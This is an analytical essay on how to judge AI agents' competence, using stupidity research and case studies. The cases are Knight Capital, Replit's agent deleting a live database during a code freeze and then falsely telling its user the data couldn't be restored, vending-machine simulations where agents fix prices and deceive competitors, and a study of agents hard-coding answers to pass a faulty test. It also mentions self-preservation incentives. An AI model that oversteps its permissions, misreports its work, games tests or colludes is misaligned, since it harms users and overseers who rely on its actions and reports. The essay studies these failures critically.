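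Judging outcomes by the user's wishes works for an assistant, but not for someone who has no user, such as a hermit who builds an ingenious water mill for himself. It seems reasonable to judge the hermit by his own goals and the assistant by the goals of whoever gave it the work.

### What people call stupid

In *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, an essay he first printed privately in 1976, the economic historian Carlo Cipolla sorted people by what their actions do to themselves and to others:

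| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| **The person gains** | Intelligent | Bandit |
| **The person loses** | Helpless | Stupid |

Cipolla also counted people as stupid if they harm others without gaining or losing anything themselves. He claimed, half in jest, that stupid people are equally common in every group, including Nobel laureates.

His idea of intelligence is close to the proposed definition, since it requires a benefit to others and no harm to oneself. It has the same problem with successful swindlers, whom it classes as bandits however clever they are. The scheme also classes a woman who gives her brother a kidney as "helpless", unless her gains include things she cares about, such as his life. Because it classifies people only by their results, a sensible investor who loses her own and her clients' money through bad luck counts as stupid.

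The psychologist Keith Stanovich looked at the reasoning instead. *What is stupid?* (Aczel, Palfi and Kekecs, 2015) summarises his finding that people's scores on intelligence tests are only weakly related to how rationally they think. For example, suppose a coat and a scarf cost $110 together, and the coat costs $100 more than the scarf. The scarf costs $5. The answer that comes to mind is $10, but then the coat would cost only $90 more. Some people don't stop to do the arithmetic, although nearly any adult can.

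Stanovich explains such errors by dividing the mind into three levels. The *autonomous* mind produces the quick answer, the *algorithmic* mind can work out a better one, and the *reflective* mind notices when that is necessary. Intelligence tests mostly measure the algorithmic mind. On this account, someone can score highly and still make foolish decisions, and a clause about incompetent failures covers something that a test of ability would miss.

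Aczel and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary people mean by "stupid". They collected 168 usable stories in which somebody had called an action stupid, or could have, about half from websites and half from students' daily reports, and wrote 12 altered versions. A total of 154 Hungarian undergraduates read the stories in sets of 15. They rated the stupidity of each action from 1 to 10 and chose its likely causes from a list of 30, such as overconfidence, inattention and low IQ. The stories fell into three groups:

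| What went wrong | Share of stories | Average rating | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident ignorance | 49% | 8.5 | Burglars who wanted phones stole GPS devices and left them on, so the police tracked them |
| Absent-mindedness or lack of practicality | 33% | 7.3 | Someone put too much air in their car's tyres |
| Lack of control | 18% | 8.0 | Someone cancelled a meeting with a good friend to keep playing video games |

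The students judged people who took risks without the necessary skill most harshly. Ignorance alone might not have produced these stories, because a person who knows their limits can ask for help or leave the task alone. This is a reason to care whether an AI system can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

Aczel and colleagues changed only the seriousness of the consequences in six stories to test whether results affect which actions readers call stupid. Their figures imply that about 56% of readers called an action stupid when the consequences were minor, and about 80% when they were serious. In six other stories, they changed how responsible the person was, and the share rose from about 61% to 75% when the person was more responsible. The participants were students from one country, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

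The same decision can have different consequences, which is a problem for any definition based on outcomes. A driver who reads a text message and gets home safely has made the same decision as one who does the same and hits a cyclist. The first driver's recklessness isn't evident from a single trip, but it probably would be from a record of many trips.

### When harming oneself is a mistake

Needless self-harm is usually a sign of bad planning. Bostrom argues that almost any agent with a goal about the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it doesn't value survival itself, because it can usually do more for the goal if it still exists. But he notes that software can make exact copies of itself, so the loss of one copy may not matter. A program that deletes itself after finishing a job might have done what its owner wanted.

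A rule against all self-harm could also reward an assistant for resisting when its owner tried to switch it off, because it would lose points whenever it stopped working. The rule is safer if it covers only damage that defeats the system's intended purpose. A firefighter who goes back into a burning building would then pass, while an assistant that locked itself out of the payroll records halfway through a repair would fail.

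### A broker, a database and a vending machine

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) findings about what happened there on 1 August 2012. One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that the routine used to detect when an order was complete, and never tested the routine again.

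In July 2012 Knight's staff installed new code that reused the old routine's switch, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. When the market opened, that server started the old routine, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old routine too.

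In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told him, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to undo database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's account of why it did something is weak evidence of the real cause.

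Agents can also fail in less dramatic ways. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was simple, but performance often got worse over time. The Decoder describes a typical collapse, in which an agent wrongly believes a delivery has arrived, then repeats itself or gives up. Every model had some runs like this, and they rarely recovered. Collapses happened regardless of how much text the model could take in at once, so a simple lack of space doesn't explain them.

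| | Lack of competence? | Wrong goal? | Missing limit? | Who bore the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Yes, in how staff installed and tested the code | No, the aim was to fill customers' orders | Yes, nothing compared outgoing orders with incoming ones or stopped trading automatically | Mostly Knight, though some other traders got worse prices |
| Replit's agent | Yes, it was wrong about recovery | Unclear, since it broke an explicit instruction | Yes, it could reach the live database | Lemkin, until he recovered the data |
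| Vending-Bench agents | Yes, they lost track of events and didn't recover | No, the aim was to run the business | Partly, since a supervisor could have stopped a failing run | Nobody, because the business was simulated |

Knight's software was fast and perfectly repeatable, which made the loss worse. It could not detect that the orders were already complete, although another part of Knight's system had recorded this. A person placing the same trades by hand would have managed only a few in 45 minutes, and would probably have asked why the customer needed so many shares. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

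Limits can reduce harm without making a system more intelligent. After the deletion, Replit separated its agent's development databases from the live ones and began work on a planning-only mode. The same model would then do less damage with the same judgment. Under a definition based on outcomes, some of the credit for avoiding a disaster belongs to the safeguards. That is fair when a company compares whole products, but it makes the number of disasters a poor measure of the model alone.

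The vending agents have improved. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes hostile suppliers. A chart Andon Labs presented at a 2026 conference (AI Engineer, 2026) shows the final balances of leading Western models rising by about $800 a month, but it omits models that made no profit. The headline score is also an average of five runs, so it can hide a collapse in an individual run.

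Conventional software is still hard to beat at this kind of work. *AutoVend* (2026) gave agents a network of 20 machines and a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit cost money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that controlled stock with fixed rules.

More capable agents can also cause a different kind of harm. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices, but Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Fixing prices benefits the owners at the customers' expense, so Cipolla would call the sellers bandits. When Sol broke the agreement, it deceived its competitors, but its customers paid less.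 All of this behavior was competent, but the owners, competitors and customers could each disagree about whether it was desirable.

### Passing the test by cheating

An agent can also satisfy the scoring rule while failing the person who wrote it. Suppose a company tests a new payroll program on the case of an employee who worked 45 hours at $20 an hour. The correct pay is $950, but someone forgot the overtime rate and entered $900 as the expected answer, so a correct program will fail the test. Rather than report the mistake, as an honest programmer would, a dishonest one adds a line that returns $900 for exactly those hours at that rate. The program then passes the test but underpays every employee who works 45 hours at $20 an hour by $50.

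In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test of this kind. Vaid told them not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The 17 experiments included about 20,000 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent.

Only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. Other Luna agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled by whether the automatic check had accepted them. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. A single example raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test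 in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid found evidence that a teammate's cheat both showed agents how to pass and suggested that cheating was allowed. In one group, 68 agents worked alone and saw no cheat, but read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of them cheated, so apparent permission was often enough. But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated, because they had learned the method despite the rejections.

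Warnings from honest teammates helped, especially if they came early. When the record included one cheater whose work was unlabeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

A cheating agent can meet most of the proposed definition. It can be quick, and Luna passed the faulty test very reliably after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote original code, so the result was new in a modest sense. The word "desirable" can exclude such an agent only if it refers to what the user wanted, because the agent did succeed on the test.

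Judging an agent by its score rather than by what the user intended has some merit. Anyone can check a score, whereas intentions are often vague, and a person who sets a bad test deserves some of the blame. A builder who follows a faulty plan may still expect to be paid. But Vaid's agents didn't have to guess what the user wanted, because their instructions included the rule against cheating. Users who can't trust a passing score also have to check every success.

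The definition should therefore base success on what the user intended, as far as the instructions and common sense make that clear. If a manager intends to underpay the staff and an assistant finds a clever way to do it, the assistant has succeeded at its task. An evaluator can record the harm to the employees separately, without counting it as incompetence.

Testing is harder when intentions count. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which an agent cannot write special cases for in advance. The hidden tests must also be correct. On the problems in this study, an agent could pass every visible test only by breaking the rules, so a perfect score on those tests would have been the worst possible result.
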